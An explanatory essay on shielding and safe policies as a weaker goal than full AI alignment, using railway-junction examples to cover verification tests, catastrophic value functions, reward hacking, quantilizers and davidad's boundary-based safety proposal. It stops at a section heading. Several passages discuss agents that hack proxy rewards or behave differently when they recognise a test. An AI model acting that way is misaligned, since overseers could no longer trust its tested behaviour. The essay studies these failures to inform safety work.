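# Safe policies and shielding as a weaker alternative to full alignment

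## Safe behaviour and aligned values

AI alignment is the project of building artificial agents whose goals match those of the people they serve. A more modest aim is to keep an agent from doing certain destructive things, whatever its goals. Railways and power stations have long used protective devices that intervene when the main controller is about to do something dangerous, and computer scientists have more recently applied the idea to machines that learn. In one version, called shielding, a separate program uses a model of the surroundings to work out which actions could end in disaster, and blocks them. The modest aim is attractive because nobody knows how to write down everything that people value, whereas a rule like "do not let the trains collide" is short. People can still disagree about how much such a rule protects and how much useful work it prevents.

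### Agents, policies and rewards

In this research, an agent is a system that repeatedly observes a situation and chooses an action. *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a delivery drone in a city divided into a grid of cells. At each step, the drone observes which cell it is in and moves north, east, south or west. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose a move based on what it has observed. A policy can involve chance, such as moving north nine times in ten and east otherwise.

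Wind makes the drone's moves unreliable. From one cell near a building, the action "north" takes the drone north with probability p, but with probability 1 − p the wind carries it north-east into the building. A Markov decision process (MDP) models such situations by specifying the possible states, the actions available in each, and the probabilities of what each action leads to. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

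So far the model leaves out what the drone is for. A reward function supplies that. It is a numerical score of states or actions that stands for what someone wants, so a delivered parcel might score high and a long detour low. In reinforcement learning, the agent tries actions, receives rewards, and gradually shifts its policy towards whatever earns more. The value of a policy from a state s is the total reward it can expect from there on, usually with later rewards counting for less:

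V(s) = the expected sum of R(s₀) + γR(s₁) + γ²R(s₂) + …, starting from s₀ = s

Here R is the reward function, s₀, s₁, s₂ are the states the agent passes through, and γ is a number below 1 that discounts future rewards.

Many current policies are large neural networks. People can often test and watch such an agent but cannot read its inner workings, so it makes sense to place protection outside it. A wrapper is any component outside the agent that checks proposed actions before they take effect. A shield is a wrapper that engineers compute from a model of the environment and a statement of what is forbidden. Könighofer and colleagues stress that this statement is independent of the agent's learning objective. The same shield could guard a drone trained for speed and one trained to save its battery.

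### Two definitions at a railway junction

The two aims are easiest to compare in an example small enough to write out in full. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) puts an agent in charge of a junction that two trains are approaching. Two switches decide whether each train goes straight or turns, which makes four outcomes. People like it best when both trains go straight. A needless turn slows a train down, and if both trains turn, they crash. Cross and colleagues score the outcomes on a scale from 0 (the worst imaginable) to 1 (the best imaginable).

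| Train 1 | Train 2 | Human value | Shortfall from the best | Crash? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| straight | straight | 0.9 | 0 | no |
| straight | turns | 0.7 | 0.2 | no |
| turns | straight | 0.4 | 0.5 | no |
| turns | turns | 0.0 | 0.9 | yes |

(Delaying train 1 evidently matters more than delaying train 2. Perhaps it is the express.)

To say which of these an aligned agent may choose, one needs a definition of alignment. Brown, Schneider and colleagues (2021), in *Value Alignment Verification*, compare what a policy achieves with the best that any policy could achieve, and they do the scoring with the human's reward function. Write Vmax(s) for the highest value that any policy can reach from state s. A policy with value V(s) is value-aligned within a margin ε if

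Vmax(s) − V(s) ≤ ε, for every state s.

With ε = 0 the policy must be optimal. The junction involves a single decision, so a policy's value there is the human value of the outcome, and only the first row passes. With ε = 0.2 the second row also passes, and with ε = 0.5 the third does too.

This definition concerns what the agent does, so an agent with a quite different reward function (one that rewards punctuality, say) still counts as exactly aligned if every policy that is best by its own function is also best by the human's. The definition also covers every state, including those the agent never encounters. An agent that runs the junction perfectly for a year is therefore not aligned if it would have blundered in a snowstorm that never came.

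A safe policy needs no reward function at all. Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026), in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*, start from a set of bad states and a threshold ν (the Greek letter nu). A policy is safe if

Pr(the agent ever reaches a bad state, from the starting state) ≤ ν.

A safety specification explicitly defines which states or sequences of actions are forbidden. At the junction, the crash is the only forbidden state. When ν is zero, three of the four outcomes are safe, but only one is exactly aligned.

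A very simple wrapper can enforce this by locking either switch straight when the other is set to turn. Its designer doesn't need to know that people rate the outcomes at 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4. This advantage grows with the size of the junction. Twenty switches have more than a million combined settings, too many for people to rate one by one, while a rule against sending two trains onto the same stretch of track stays the same length.

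The word "ever" in the definition matters because small risks add up over time. A junction with a 1 in 10,000 chance of a crash each day has about a 63 per cent chance of at least one crash in 10,000 days, and given unlimited time a crash is practically certain. Könighofer and colleagues point out that over an infinite future a probabilistic threshold becomes almost as strict as an absolute ban. Designers therefore often measure the risk over a fixed number of steps, set for example by the length of a mission or the life of a battery.

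### Why neither notion contains the other

In general, neither safety nor alignment implies the other, even though the aligned outcome in the table is one of the three safe ones.

An agent can easily be safe without being useful. If the agent had a fifth option, to hold both trains at a red signal forever, doing so would prevent any crash and be safe for any ν, including zero, but it would be useless. An agent that made train 1 turn every time would also be perfectly safe, but it would deliver 0.4 when 0.9 was available. Doing nothing is trivially safe only where standing still is harmless, and a drone that stops its rotors crashes. Heck and colleagues assume that at least one safe policy exists. Könighofer and colleagues write that when no safe action exists, the practical solution is to lower the safety requirements if possible.

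An agent can also end up doing nothing without anyone having planned it. Berdoz and Wattenhofer (2024), in *Can an AI Agent Safely Run a Government?*, consider an agent that sets things like tax rates and public spending. They count its policy as approximately aligned if society's long-run welfare comes within ε of the best possible. Their "considerably weaker" notion of a safe policy requires only that the agent avoid destructive states, from which even the best policy could no longer bring expected welfare up to a chosen floor. To make a black-box policy safe in this sense, they remove every action that they cannot verify with a world model, which is a description of how the environment responds to actions. The method works with a world model of any quality, but with a worse model they can verify fewer actions, and with a bad enough one the safe policy takes no action at all.

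"Safe" means something different here than in Heck and colleagues' definition. A welfare floor still requires some measure of how well people are doing, whereas a set of bad states does not. If we read the junction's numbers as the welfare still attainable after each outcome, a floor of 0.5 would rule out both the crash and delaying train 1.

An aligned agent can also be unsafe. Suppose that sending both trains straight takes them over worn track that causes a crash one time in a hundred, while turning train 2 avoids this risk entirely. Going straight is now worth 0.99 × 0.9 = 0.891, which is still more than 0.7, so an agent that maximises human value will go straight. It is exactly aligned, with ε = 0, but if the railway has set ν at one in a thousand, its crash risk is ten times the limit. If the crash probability is p, the agent will go straight whenever 0.9(1 − p) > 0.7, which means it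 will accept any crash risk below 2/9, or about 22%.

A fair objection is that people who dread crashes should have scored the crash far lower. If a crash counts as −c instead of 0, the agent switches to the detour once p exceeds 0.2/(0.9 + c), so c has to be about 199 for it to switch at one in a thousand. With that penalty in the reward function, the aligned policy in this example is safe too. The conflict therefore depends on whether the reward function already contains the right penalty for disaster. Finding that penalty is part of what makes human values hard to specify, and using a threshold avoids having to rely on it.

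The margin ε leaves another gap, even with the original trains and undamaged track. A policy that crashes the trains once in a thousand times and otherwise acts optimally falls only 0.0009 short of the optimum, which is within almost any margin people would set in practice. Rare events have little effect on an average, which is a reason to treat them separately.

### What people want from the weaker goal

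Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, draws on safety engineering to argue that safety and alignment are different kinds of requirement, so neither can stand in for the other. A system requirement specifies what the system should do to satisfy somebody's intent, and Khlaaf counts value alignment as a requirement of this kind. A safety requirement limits the harm that the system may do to its surroundings, including harm it does while satisfying that intent. Khlaaf's example is a self-driving car. The system requirement is that the car get into the right lane for an approaching turn. The safety requirement is that it not cross a lane boundary if doing so would force another road user, travelling at a legal speed, to brake, accelerate or corner at more than 2 metres per second squared. The car could meet the system requirement and violate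 the safety requirement in the same lane change.

The argument is persuasive because the other driver had no say in where the car was going. "The human's reward function" always belongs to some particular human or group, and somebody else may be harmed. Khlaaf adds that good intentions do not remove the need for a separate risk assessment, since complex systems cause harm even when they meet a well-meant specification. However, the two kinds of statement are less separate than this suggests, because somebody had to judge that forcing another driver to brake matters and that 2 metres per second squared is too much. Those are judgements about what people value. A safety specification needs fewer of them than a full account of human values would, and it states them openly.

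A safety specification covers only what its writers thought to include. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue in *What Is AI Safety?* that the field should cover all work aimed at preventing or reducing harms from AI systems, including bias and loss of privacy as well as catastrophes. By that standard, a policy that is "safe" in the mathematical sense can still be quite harmful. For example, if the specification only forbids train crashes, an agent could meet it while always delaying the train from the poorer suburb.

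Researchers who worry about AI systems far more capable than people often complain that if the goal is only "safety", a useless machine counts as a success, since a pocket calculator will never destroy the world. They want a system that is harmless but also capable enough to help protect the world from the next developer's less careful system. Some conclude, pessimistically, that anyone who could keep such a capable system from killing people would probably have solved most of the alignment problem already, so the goal would be hardly weaker than full alignment.

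Safe behaviour plainly doesn't require aligned values in the junction example, because a locked switch works without having any values. The claim that it does require them becomes more plausible as the agent becomes more capable and its environment more open, until nobody can list the bad states or foresee how the agent might reach them. It is an open question at what point safe behaviour stops being easier to achieve than full alignment.

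In *What is it to solve the alignment problem?*, the philosopher Carlsmith treats usefulness as a second goal alongside safety. Safety means avoiding a loss of control, in which AI systems acting against their designers' intentions become the dominant actors on the planet. Benefits means access to the main good things that superintelligent AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it. Carlsmith calls Safety with Benefits "victory" and Safety without Benefits "costly non-failure", and would accept the second outcome if necessary. That outcome is the do-nothing policy at the scale of a civilisation, but here it counts as a partial success.

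Carlsmith also has an intermediate category, in which people have "handled" the problem without solving it. They build superintelligent agents and keep control, but cannot safely draw out most of what the agents could do. They might use the agents only for mathematics, or only in very restrictive environments. A powerful agent behind a tight wrapper fits this category well. Even solving the problem does not, in Carlsmith's view, require "complete alignment", meaning AI systems that fully share the values people would endorse after unlimited reflection. The classic case for complete alignment assumes that nobody can contain or correct a superintelligent agent, so any flaw in its goals eventually determines everything. Carlsmith does not assume this, and expects that limits on an agent's options will play some part. Motives still matter, because Carlsmith wants superintelligent help in designing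 the next generation of AI. At least some of these systems would therefore have to choose, given the options they actually face, to help keep their successors safe.

Anyone who settles for the weaker goal therefore still has three problems to solve. The first is deciding what to forbid, which is easy for two trains and much harder for an agent that sets taxes. The second is enforcing the ban on an agent whose own policy may favour forbidden actions, while leaving it free to do something useful. The third is knowing whether the ban holds when the agent is a black box and the model may omit the worn track.

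## What would be enough to guarantee alignment

The weaker goal is appealing largely because full alignment is so hard to guarantee. A short test may be enough if people can question an agent about its reward function, at least in a small and well-understood world, but if they can only watch it act, no finite number of observations is enough. Even an agent proven to share their values in almost every situation could still cause a disaster.

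### When the agent's best is also the human's best

Brown and colleagues work out what would suffice for a rational agent, meaning one that only ever takes actions that maximise its expected reward under some reward function R′. The human has a reward function R. Write OPT(R) for the set of all policies that are optimal under R. The agent is exactly aligned if

OPT(R′) ⊆ OPT(R),

that is, if every policy that is optimal under the agent's reward function is also optimal under the human's. A rational agent follows some policy in OPT(R′), and the condition makes all of them acceptable.

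The condition covers every such policy because policies can tie. Suppose the agent at the railway junction is rewarded only for keeping train 1 straight. It may happen to send train 2 straight as well, as people prefer, for years. But turning train 2 is equally good under its reward function, so the agent fails the condition. A software update that changed how it breaks ties could delay train 2 every day. An agent with stricter preferences than people have can still pass. If people consider two routes equally good, it does no harm for the agent to insist on one of them.

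For a similar reason, good behaviour is weak evidence of an aligned reward function. Brown and colleagues define a policy's consistent reward set as all the reward functions under which that policy is optimal. The set always includes the function that gives zero reward everywhere, because under that function all policies are equally good. An agent with that reward function could run the junction perfectly or crash the trains.

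Brown and colleagues therefore use a smaller set, the aligned reward set, which contains only reward functions that meet the condition above. To make membership easy to check, they assume that the human and the agent describe states with the same k features (the delay to each train, say, and whether a crash has happened) and that the reward is a weighted sum of those features. Call the agent's list of weights w′. Let Φ(s, a) be the discounted feature totals to expect if the agent takes action a in state s and then follows a policy that is optimal for the human. The agent's reward function is in the aligned set if

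w′ · (Φ(s, a) − Φ(s, b)) > 0

for every state s, every action a that is optimal for the human there, and every action b that is not. In other words, the agent's own weights must favour each right action over each wrong one. All-zero weights fail because zero is not greater than zero, and weights that produce a tie between a right and a wrong action fail in the same way. The tester computes these inequalities once, from the human's optimal policy, and can then use them on any number of agents.

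### Asking the agent

Under these assumptions, Brown and colleagues prove that any of four kinds of question is enough to verify exact alignment.

| What the tester asks for | How the tester uses the answer | Number of questions |
|---|---|---|
| The agent's reward weights | Checks the inequalities directly | 1 |
| The reward it assigns to particular states | Solves linear equations for the weights | At most k |
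| The long-run value it assigns to states and actions | Subtracts the value of what comes next to recover the rewards | At most k(d + 1), where d is the largest number of states that can follow one action |
| Which of two courses of events it prefers | Treats each answer as one inequality | Grows only logarithmically with the precision required, for random pairs |

The tests can be very short. In one small gridworld, an agent has to cross an island to a goal without stepping into the water. It gains 50 points for reaching the goal, loses 1 for each ordinary cell and loses 50 for each water cell. Two preference questions are enough to test its alignment: would it rather reach the goal than wander over more ordinary cells, and would it rather cross ordinary cells than water? Brown and colleagues also generated random gridworlds and 50 misaligned agents. Tests based on weights or preferences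 detected all of these agents. Tests that only checked what the agent would do in selected states were usually right but passed some misaligned agents.

A test for one gridworld covers only that gridworld, but Brown and colleagues also show that a tester who can build artificial environments needs just two of them to cover an infinite family of others. The method resembles how economists use gambles to measure how much somebody wants something. For example, if the best outcome counts as 1 and the crash as 0, the junction outcome in which only train 2 turns has a human value of 0.7/0.9, or about 0.78. In both test environments, the agent can stay in that state or accept a gamble between the best outcome and the crash. An agent with human values will stay in the first environment, where the chance of the best outcome is slightly below 0.78, and gamble in the second, where it is slightly above.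 Every other intermediate state gets its own pair of gambles.

If an agent makes the right choice everywhere in both environments, its reward function must be within ε(1 − γ)/2 of the human's in every state, once both are on the same scale. Here ε is the permitted shortfall and γ is the discount factor. Brown and colleagues prove that such an agent is value-aligned within ε in every environment with the same states and human reward function, even if the actions and their consequences differ. An agent that secretly ranked the crash above everything else would take the gamble in both environments and fail.

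The count of two queries is a little misleading, though, because each query requires the agent's choice in every state of the environment. With twenty switches, a single query covers more than a million states. The two reward functions must also match very closely, differing by no more than 0.0005 anywhere when ε = 0.1 and γ = 0.99.

The experiments with a driving simulator are closer to real conditions because the tester has no written reward function and must infer one from preferences between pairs of drives. With a simulated human, the best tests classified every agent correctly, and one of them needed only six of the 100 available preferences. Accuracy hardly improved beyond 50 preferences. When Brown and colleagues supplied real human preferences themselves, the best accuracy was 72%, on a set of agents chosen so that about half were aligned. That figure is uncertain because they counted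 an agent as truly aligned if its drive looked reasonable on inspection, which they concede ignores situations the car would rarely reach.

How far these results apply to more complicated agents depends on the assumptions. The linearity assumption is less restrictive than it looks, because a feature can itself be the output of a neural network. The assumption of shared features is harder to meet, since an agent may represent the world in terms that people lack. The results depend most on the rationality assumption, which lets the tester infer from a few answers what the agent will do in untested situations. That assumption would fail for an agent that recognised a test and behaved differently in it.

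### Watching the agent

A tester may only be able to put a black-box agent in a state and see what it does. Brown and colleagues prove that no finite number of such observations can certify exact alignment, even in a world with finitely many states and actions.

The proof needs only one counterexample, an agent that picks its actions at random. If a fraction p of the actions in some state are optimal, the agent passes one check there with probability p and n checks with probability pⁿ. This probability shrinks quickly as n grows but never reaches zero, so every finite test has some chance of certifying a clearly misaligned agent.

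Testing would soon expose an agent that picks actions at random, but a rare fault is harder to detect. An agent that takes the wrong action once in a thousand times has a 37% chance of passing a thousand checks in the same state, and it takes 4,603 checks to bring that chance below 1%. Repeating this for each of the roughly one million settings of twenty switches would take nearly five billion checks.

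The result rules out only certainty, so a tester who accepts a small chance of error can still learn a lot. It also assumes that the tester sees only sampled actions. If the agent revealed its exact probabilities in every state, or if the tester knew that the agent never acted at random, one pass through all the states of a finite world would be enough for certainty. That would still take a lot of testing, and it is impossible when the states are continuous, like the positions of a car.

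Anyone who tries to certify a black-box agent as perfectly safe by watching it faces the same difficulty as with alignment, because a thousand days without a crash do not rule out a crash on the next. The advantage of safety, the weaker goal, is that a wrapper can check each action before it takes effect, so nobody has to predict what the agent will choose.

### Values that are almost right

One could reply that exact alignment is too demanding, and that values very close to human ones should be good enough. Cross and colleagues test this idea in a model where developers give an agent a value function g that resembles the human value function f, then let the agent reshape the world without restriction.

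They describe the reshaping with an "optimiser". It starts from a probability distribution that gives every state of the world some chance and shifts probability towards states that g rates highly. Its power is a number k, and at k = 0 the distribution doesn't change. As k grows, the expected value of g never falls, and as k goes to infinity, almost all the probability ends up on states where g is close to its maximum. One example is the Boltzmann optimiser, which multiplies the initial probability of each state x by e^(k·g(x)) and rescales the results to add up to 1.

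The agent's value function is η-catastrophic if, for every optimiser and every starting distribution, the expected human value ends up at or below η as k goes to infinity. It is catastrophic if this holds when η is the lowest human value of any state. This definition is demanding, because a value function doesn't meet it if even one optimiser leads to a better outcome.

In the simplest version of the model, the world has a finite number of states, N, and alignment training guarantees that f and g disagree on at most a fraction β of them. Values run from 0 to 1, as in the junction example. By Theorem 4.1, a catastrophic value function can pass the training if and only if β ≥ 1/N, provided that people rate no state as 1 and do not rate all states alike. To see why, suppose the agent rates the state people like least as 1 and agrees with people about every other state. The two functions then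 disagree about only one state, but a powerful optimiser will end up there. If β is below 1/N, the functions cannot disagree about even one state, so g must equal f.

The junction has four outcomes, so the critical rate is one in four. An agent could agree with people about the three safe outcomes but rate the crash at 1.0. With a Boltzmann optimiser and equal starting chances, it crashes the trains 70% of the time at k = 10 and more than 99% at k = 50. With twenty switches there are 1,048,576 settings, and if people rate none of them as perfect, the tolerated disagreement has to be below one in 1,048,576, which means no disagreement at all.

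Under Theorem 4.2, the critical rate rises to (M + 1)/N if people rate M states as a perfect 1 and use at least three different ratings overall. A catastrophic agent must then also be wrong about all the perfect states, since otherwise some optimiser could choose one of them. If people counted 1,000 of the million settings as perfect, the agent could disagree about almost one setting in a thousand without being catastrophic in this sense.

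The difference between the two theorems is partly a matter of scale. If the railway rated its best outcome at 1 instead of 0.9, the second theorem would apply to the junction and the critical rate would double to two in four. An agent wrong only about the crash could then, at most, rate the crash as tied for best. Some optimisers would crash the trains and others would not, so the agent would not count as "catastrophic", but nobody should trust it.

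The assumption of a uniform disagreement rate is also open to question. It counts an error about a crash the same as an error about a trivial delay, whereas a sensible tester would look hardest at the dangerous states. In a second version of the model, developers can choose which regions to sample most heavily. The world and the value functions are continuous, and training ensures that f and g rarely differ by more than a small tolerance. Cross and colleagues prove that even then a catastrophic value function can always pass, however small the tolerance and however rarely it may be exceeded. Their construction adds a spike to g at the worst state, so thin that sampling almost never hits it. Even a tester who examined only the worst state could not exclude an agent that overvalues a state almost as bad.

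These theorems show that catastrophic value functions can pass, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues acknowledge this and call the spike "not particularly natural". A preference for simple functions might make such spikes rare, but they find that this depends on how one measures simplicity. The theorems also describe the limit of unbounded optimising power. Every real agent has a finite k, and an agent with little power may do no great harm even with a badly flawed value function.

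A limit on the largest disagreement anywhere would give much better protection. Suppose that f and g never differ by more than δ. Let x be the state people like best and y the one the agent likes best. Then

f(y) ≥ g(y) − δ ≥ g(x) − δ ≥ f(x) − 2δ,

so people lose at most 2δ even if the agent is all-powerful. Cross, in the post *When is unlimited optimization catastrophic*, agrees that a limit of this kind excludes the worst cases but doubts that anyone could enforce it, because one small local change can break it. The two-environment test of Brown and colleagues does establish this kind of limit. To get it, they had to assume a tester who could build worlds at will and see the agent's choice in every state.

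### Leaving things out

The errors so far have been about particular states, but designers are perhaps more likely to leave out a whole kind of value because they cannot measure it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several attributes that people want more of and limited resources to provide them. The agent's objective includes only some of these attributes. If the agent settles on a state that is best by this objective, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum, because otherwise the agent could reduce it a little to gain more of an included one.

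One example is a system that recommends content. Its designers want advertising revenue, good engagement, diversity and community well-being. The total human value is the sum of these four attributes, and because attention is limited, their squares can add up to at most 100. The highest possible total is 20, with each attribute at 5. If the system optimizes only revenue and engagement, those two end up at about 7.1 each and the others at zero, for a total of about 14.1. Whether this leaves people worse off depends on where they started.

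Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also give a condition under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. Roughly, going too far in any direction must lead to an impossible or unacceptable state, and at least one unmentioned attribute must be able to fall far enough. Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this condition is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because the attribute may not be able to fall that far. In an example with two attributes, happiness and beauty, an agent that maximises happiness alone ends up with a total of about 4.25, which is worse than starting with 3 of each but slightly better than starting with 2 of each. The condition is too strong because it excludes any value function with a worst possible level, although optimisation can still do harm when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

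Neth also points out that an objective can include everything people value and still give those things the wrong relative weights. Cross and colleagues study this case. An agent that runs a restaurant might value both the number of meals served and the satisfaction of the customers. Its budget is fixed, so better ingredients mean fewer meals. Any point on the frontier, where more of one means less of the other, is optimal for some value function that increases with both. An agent that gives too little weight to satisfaction may serve as many terrible meals as the budget allows.

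If an incomplete objective is so risky, one might look for a simplified objective, or proxy, that never misleads the agent. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe et al., 2022) examines when such a proxy exists. Reward hacking happens when an agent does well by the proxy and badly by the true reward function. The paper calls two reward functions hackable if they rank some pair of policies in opposite orders. For example, suppose people want a robot to clean three rooms and value each room equally. If they reward it only for the attic and the bedroom, the proxy and the true reward function never rank two cleaning plans in opposite orders. If they reward it only for the attic, the proxy ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms, while the true reward function ranks it below.

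According to the main theorem, when the agent can choose any policy, including those that involve chance, two reward functions are unhackable only if they rank all policies identically or one of them assigns every policy the same value. A policy's value is a weighted sum of how often it takes each action in each state, so a reward function defines a direction of improvement in the space of these frequencies. If two reward functions define different directions, some small change always increases the policy's value under one and decreases it under the other.

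A ban on crashes is hackable if designers turn it into a reward function. For example, a proxy reward could give every outcome at the junction a score of 1 except a crash, which scores 0. A policy that always delays train 1 then scores 1 on the proxy and 0.4 on human value. A policy that sends both trains straight 99% of the time and crashes them 1% of the time scores 0.99 on the proxy and 0.891 on human value. An agent that maximises the proxy will prefer the first policy, although people's ratings favour the second. Hacking this proxy makes the junction safer, so a hackable reward function does not always lead to disaster.

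Skalse and colleagues accept that their definition is arguably too strict. It counts a proxy as hackable even for undervaluing a good outcome the agent would never have reached anyway, such as solving climate change while learning to wash dishes. When the agent has finitely many policies, useful unhackable proxies always exist. Later work has loosened the definition. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw and colleagues (2024) start from a base policy under which the proxy and the true reward are correlated, and define reward hacking as optimising the proxy in a way that gives a lower true reward than the base policy did. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) adopts this version as the less strict of the two. It seems closer to the usual fear that the agent will leave people worse off than if they had carried on as before.

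Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, note that most known examples of reward hacking are benign and that developers can typically correct the objective. But they argue that a sufficiently capable agent pursuing a fixed objective in a complex environment will tend towards catastrophe.

### Optimising less

The danger in these models grows with optimising power. *New paper* (2015), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the example of an agent that maximises its stock market winnings with no regard for whether it causes a crash. One response is to use less optimising power, and Jessica Taylor of MIRI designed the quantilizer to do this. It starts from a distribution of actions that people trust, ranks the actions by the agent's value function, and picks at random from the top fraction q instead of looking for the very best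 action.

At the junction, the trusted distribution could be the record of what human signallers did. Suppose they sent both trains straight nine times in ten and caused a crash once in a million. An agent that ranks the crash first, with q set to one tenth, will crash the trains once in 100,000 times and otherwise send both straight. In general, no action becomes more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the trusted distribution, however highly the agent rates it, and this holds even if nobody knows which action is dangerous.

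The risk still adds up. Over 10,000 days with one decision a day, the signallers would have about a 1% chance of causing a crash, and the quantilizer about 9.5%. *Embedded Agency* (2019) compares the method to picking from a large heap of apples with one rotten apple, and asks where the trusted distribution would come from. For signalling, it could come from the signallers' records, but there is no record of safe behaviour for tasks that no human has done.

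Cross and colleagues consider quantilizers promising. Google DeepMind researchers are less hopeful in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025). They argue that weaker optimisation restricts everything the agent does, good and bad, and they do not expect the protection to be worth the loss in performance. They see more promise in limiting how far ahead training encourages the agent to plan, which leaves its performance on short tasks intact.

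### Forbidding the crash

Skalse and colleagues conclude that, in practice, preventing reward hacking means limiting either the optimisation or the set of policies the agent can follow. A safety specification limits the set of policies. The junction agent that rates the crash at 1.0 shows how much difference this can make. The table uses a Boltzmann optimiser that starts with equal probability on each available outcome, first with all four outcomes available and then with the crash ruled out.

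| Optimising power k | Chance of a crash if nothing forbids it | Expected human value, crash possible | Expected human value, crash forbidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 25% | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| 10 | 70% | 0.26 | 0.87 |
| 50 | 99% | 0.01 | 0.90 |

The agent has the same values with or without the ban. If there is no ban, giving the agent more power makes a crash at the junction closer to certain. Once the ban is in place, the remaining outcome that the agent rates highest is also the one humans rate highest, so more power makes the agent more useful.

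The second part of that result involved some luck, because the agent was wrong only about the crash. If it had also rated delaying train 1 at 0.95, the ban would still prevent the crash, but a powerful agent would delay train 1 every time.

The ban also works only if somebody knew to include the crash. A specification that misses the one disastrous state a powerful agent overrates is no safer than a value function that gets one state wrong. Its writers do have a shorter rule to write, and they can forbid any setting they are unsure about if they accept some delays. But if one of the million settings sends a heavy train over a bridge too weak to hold it, and nobody has told them about the bridge, a rule against collisions will allow that setting.

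## Deciding which actions count as destructive

A rule against collisions could be extended to cover the weak bridge, landslides and fires on board, and still miss something. Since people get hurt in all these accidents, the rule could instead forbid actions that hurt people. It would then cover the bridge even if nobody who wrote the rule had heard of it, although somebody would still have to predict the collapse. The hard part is describing harm generally enough to cover disasters nobody thought of and precisely enough for a machine to apply the description.

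### Keeping a few numbers near zero

David Dalrymple, a researcher who writes as davidad, thinks that such a description exists, at least for the worst disasters. He named this claim the deontic sufficiency hypothesis ("deontic" means "concerning duties") in *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, a December 2022 draft of a plan for getting help from a powerful AI system without having to trust it. The hypothesis is about trajectories, which are courses of events over a finite period as a world model describes them. Each trajectory gets a score on several features, and every score is either zero or negative. According to the hypothesis, there is a set of features, all of them understandable to humans, that meets two conditions:

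- If all the features stay near zero, people can be reasonably confident that humanity will very probably survive.
- Technology within the reach of present science can very probably keep the features at zero.

At the railway, one feature might be minus the number of people injured in a day. It is zero on an ordinary day and −40 on a day when a crash injures 40 people. Because it never rises above zero, running the trains on time earns no credit that could make up for an injury. It also matters that the trajectories are finite, because a wrapper can only enforce rules whose violations show up after finitely many steps.

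Either condition is easy to meet alone. A ban on changing anything anywhere would keep people safe from the agent, but nobody could comply with it. A ban on nuclear explosions is feasible, but plenty of other things could kill everyone. davidad expects to find a property Q that does both jobs and lies between two extremes:

everything people would endorse after ideal reflection ⇒ Q ⇒ not killing everyone

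An agent that respected all human values would satisfy Q, and an agent that satisfied Q would not kill everyone. As davidad points out, there is a "vast moral gulf" between respecting all human values and not killing everyone. This leaves many possible choices for Q, but it doesn't show that any of them is short enough to write down.

In *Davidad's Bold Plan for Alignment*, Kolly and Segerie relay an analogy from davidad. Someone who keeps the sound level below 80 decibels can be confident that their hearing is safe without understanding music. The limit doesn't depend on whether the music is good, and silence satisfies it. Choosing the limit requires some knowledge of ears, but people can agree about ears more easily than about songs. The hypothesis amounts to a hope that human survival can also be protected by limiting something similarly measurable.

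People could also judge an agent's plans case by case, without writing anything down formally. davidad replies that such judgements are inconsistent between people and within one person, and that laws seem to have greatly reduced bad behaviour by drawing increasingly formal lines around it. Besides ruling out bad things, Q would guarantee some minimum of good things, such as enough resources for everyone to keep at least their previous standard of living.

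It is less clear how long such features would have to work. Kolly and Segerie report that davidad hopes for features that keep people safe for a few weeks, until somebody finds a better solution. They warn that relying on a partial solution for decades could be risky. Yet the 2022 draft suggests that the agent's top-level policy might run for decades. That seems reasonable only if people can keep revising the features.

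For an initial period, davidad would score only how the agent's own actions change the features. Otherwise, wars and epidemics already under way would push the features below zero on the first day, and no technology could meet the second condition.

davidad has since moved on. A note added to the draft in 2024 calls it largely outdated by Safeguarded AI, a British research programme that he went on to direct. According to The Cognitive Revolution's *Alignment with Awakening*, a podcast page with an introduction written by an AI model, he has now left that programme and wants AI systems to cultivate wisdom and care for others. He became more optimistic after talking to recent models, but warns listeners not to change their minds on the strength of his conviction. None of this refutes the hypothesis. It does mean that its best-known advocate now puts more hope in agents with good values.

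### Boundaries around people

The original optimism rested largely on work by Andrew Critch and Scott Garrabrant on boundaries, the divisions between a living thing and its surroundings. Kolly and Segerie write that davidad would express most of the features as violations of Markov blankets, which are a statistical version of boundaries. Let I be the state of everything inside a person, O the state of everything outside, and B the state of what lies between them, roughly the skin and the senses. B is a Markov blanket if

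P(I, O | B) = P(I | B) × P(O | B).

Once you know the state of the blanket B, knowing more about the outside doesn't help you predict the inside. Checking whether an action breaks this condition doesn't require a theory of the good life. An insult reaches a person only through the ears, so the blanket stays intact. A bullet breaks it, because the state of the person's lungs then depends directly on an object that came from outside.

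The test covers violence and pandemics, because bullets and viruses both enter the body from outside. It doesn't cover cancer, which develops from the person's own cells. An agent that only protects boundaries has no reason to cure cancer, and would have to cross the person's boundary to treat it. This omission is acceptable for the purposes of the hypothesis, because cancer kills a great many people but doesn't threaten humanity's survival, whereas a pandemic might.

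A surgeon also cuts through the boundary, for the patient's benefit. The patient's consent usually settles that case, although the specification then needs a definition of consent. A harder case is an agent that runs the whole economy until people have forgotten how to run it themselves, and then stops maintaining the machines. People starve even though nothing has pierced their skin. A defender of boundaries can say that the agent broke a promise and so took something from those who relied on it, or can appeal to the guaranteed minimum of resources. Either reply would work, but both add ethical content to Q that isn't in the formula for a Markov blanket.

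More ethics comes in when the agent has to combine the boundaries of many people. One version of the proposal imagines a single powerful AI system as a "night watchman" that protects everyone's basic security and does nothing else. It tries to maximise

U = the minimum, over all citizens i, of bᵢ and rᵢ,

where bᵢ is zero if citizen i's boundary is intact and negative if something has violated it, and rᵢ is zero if the citizen has a basic share of natural resources and negative if not. Taking the minimum prevents the watchman from sacrificing one person for the convenience of a million. But suppose an accident has already left one citizen at −10. U is now −10 and stays there if the watchman does −9 of damage to everybody else. Adding up the violations would fix this problem and create another, because the watchman would then injure one person to spare two others the same injury. A definition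 of boundaries cannot settle which of these is right.

### Listing forbidden acts

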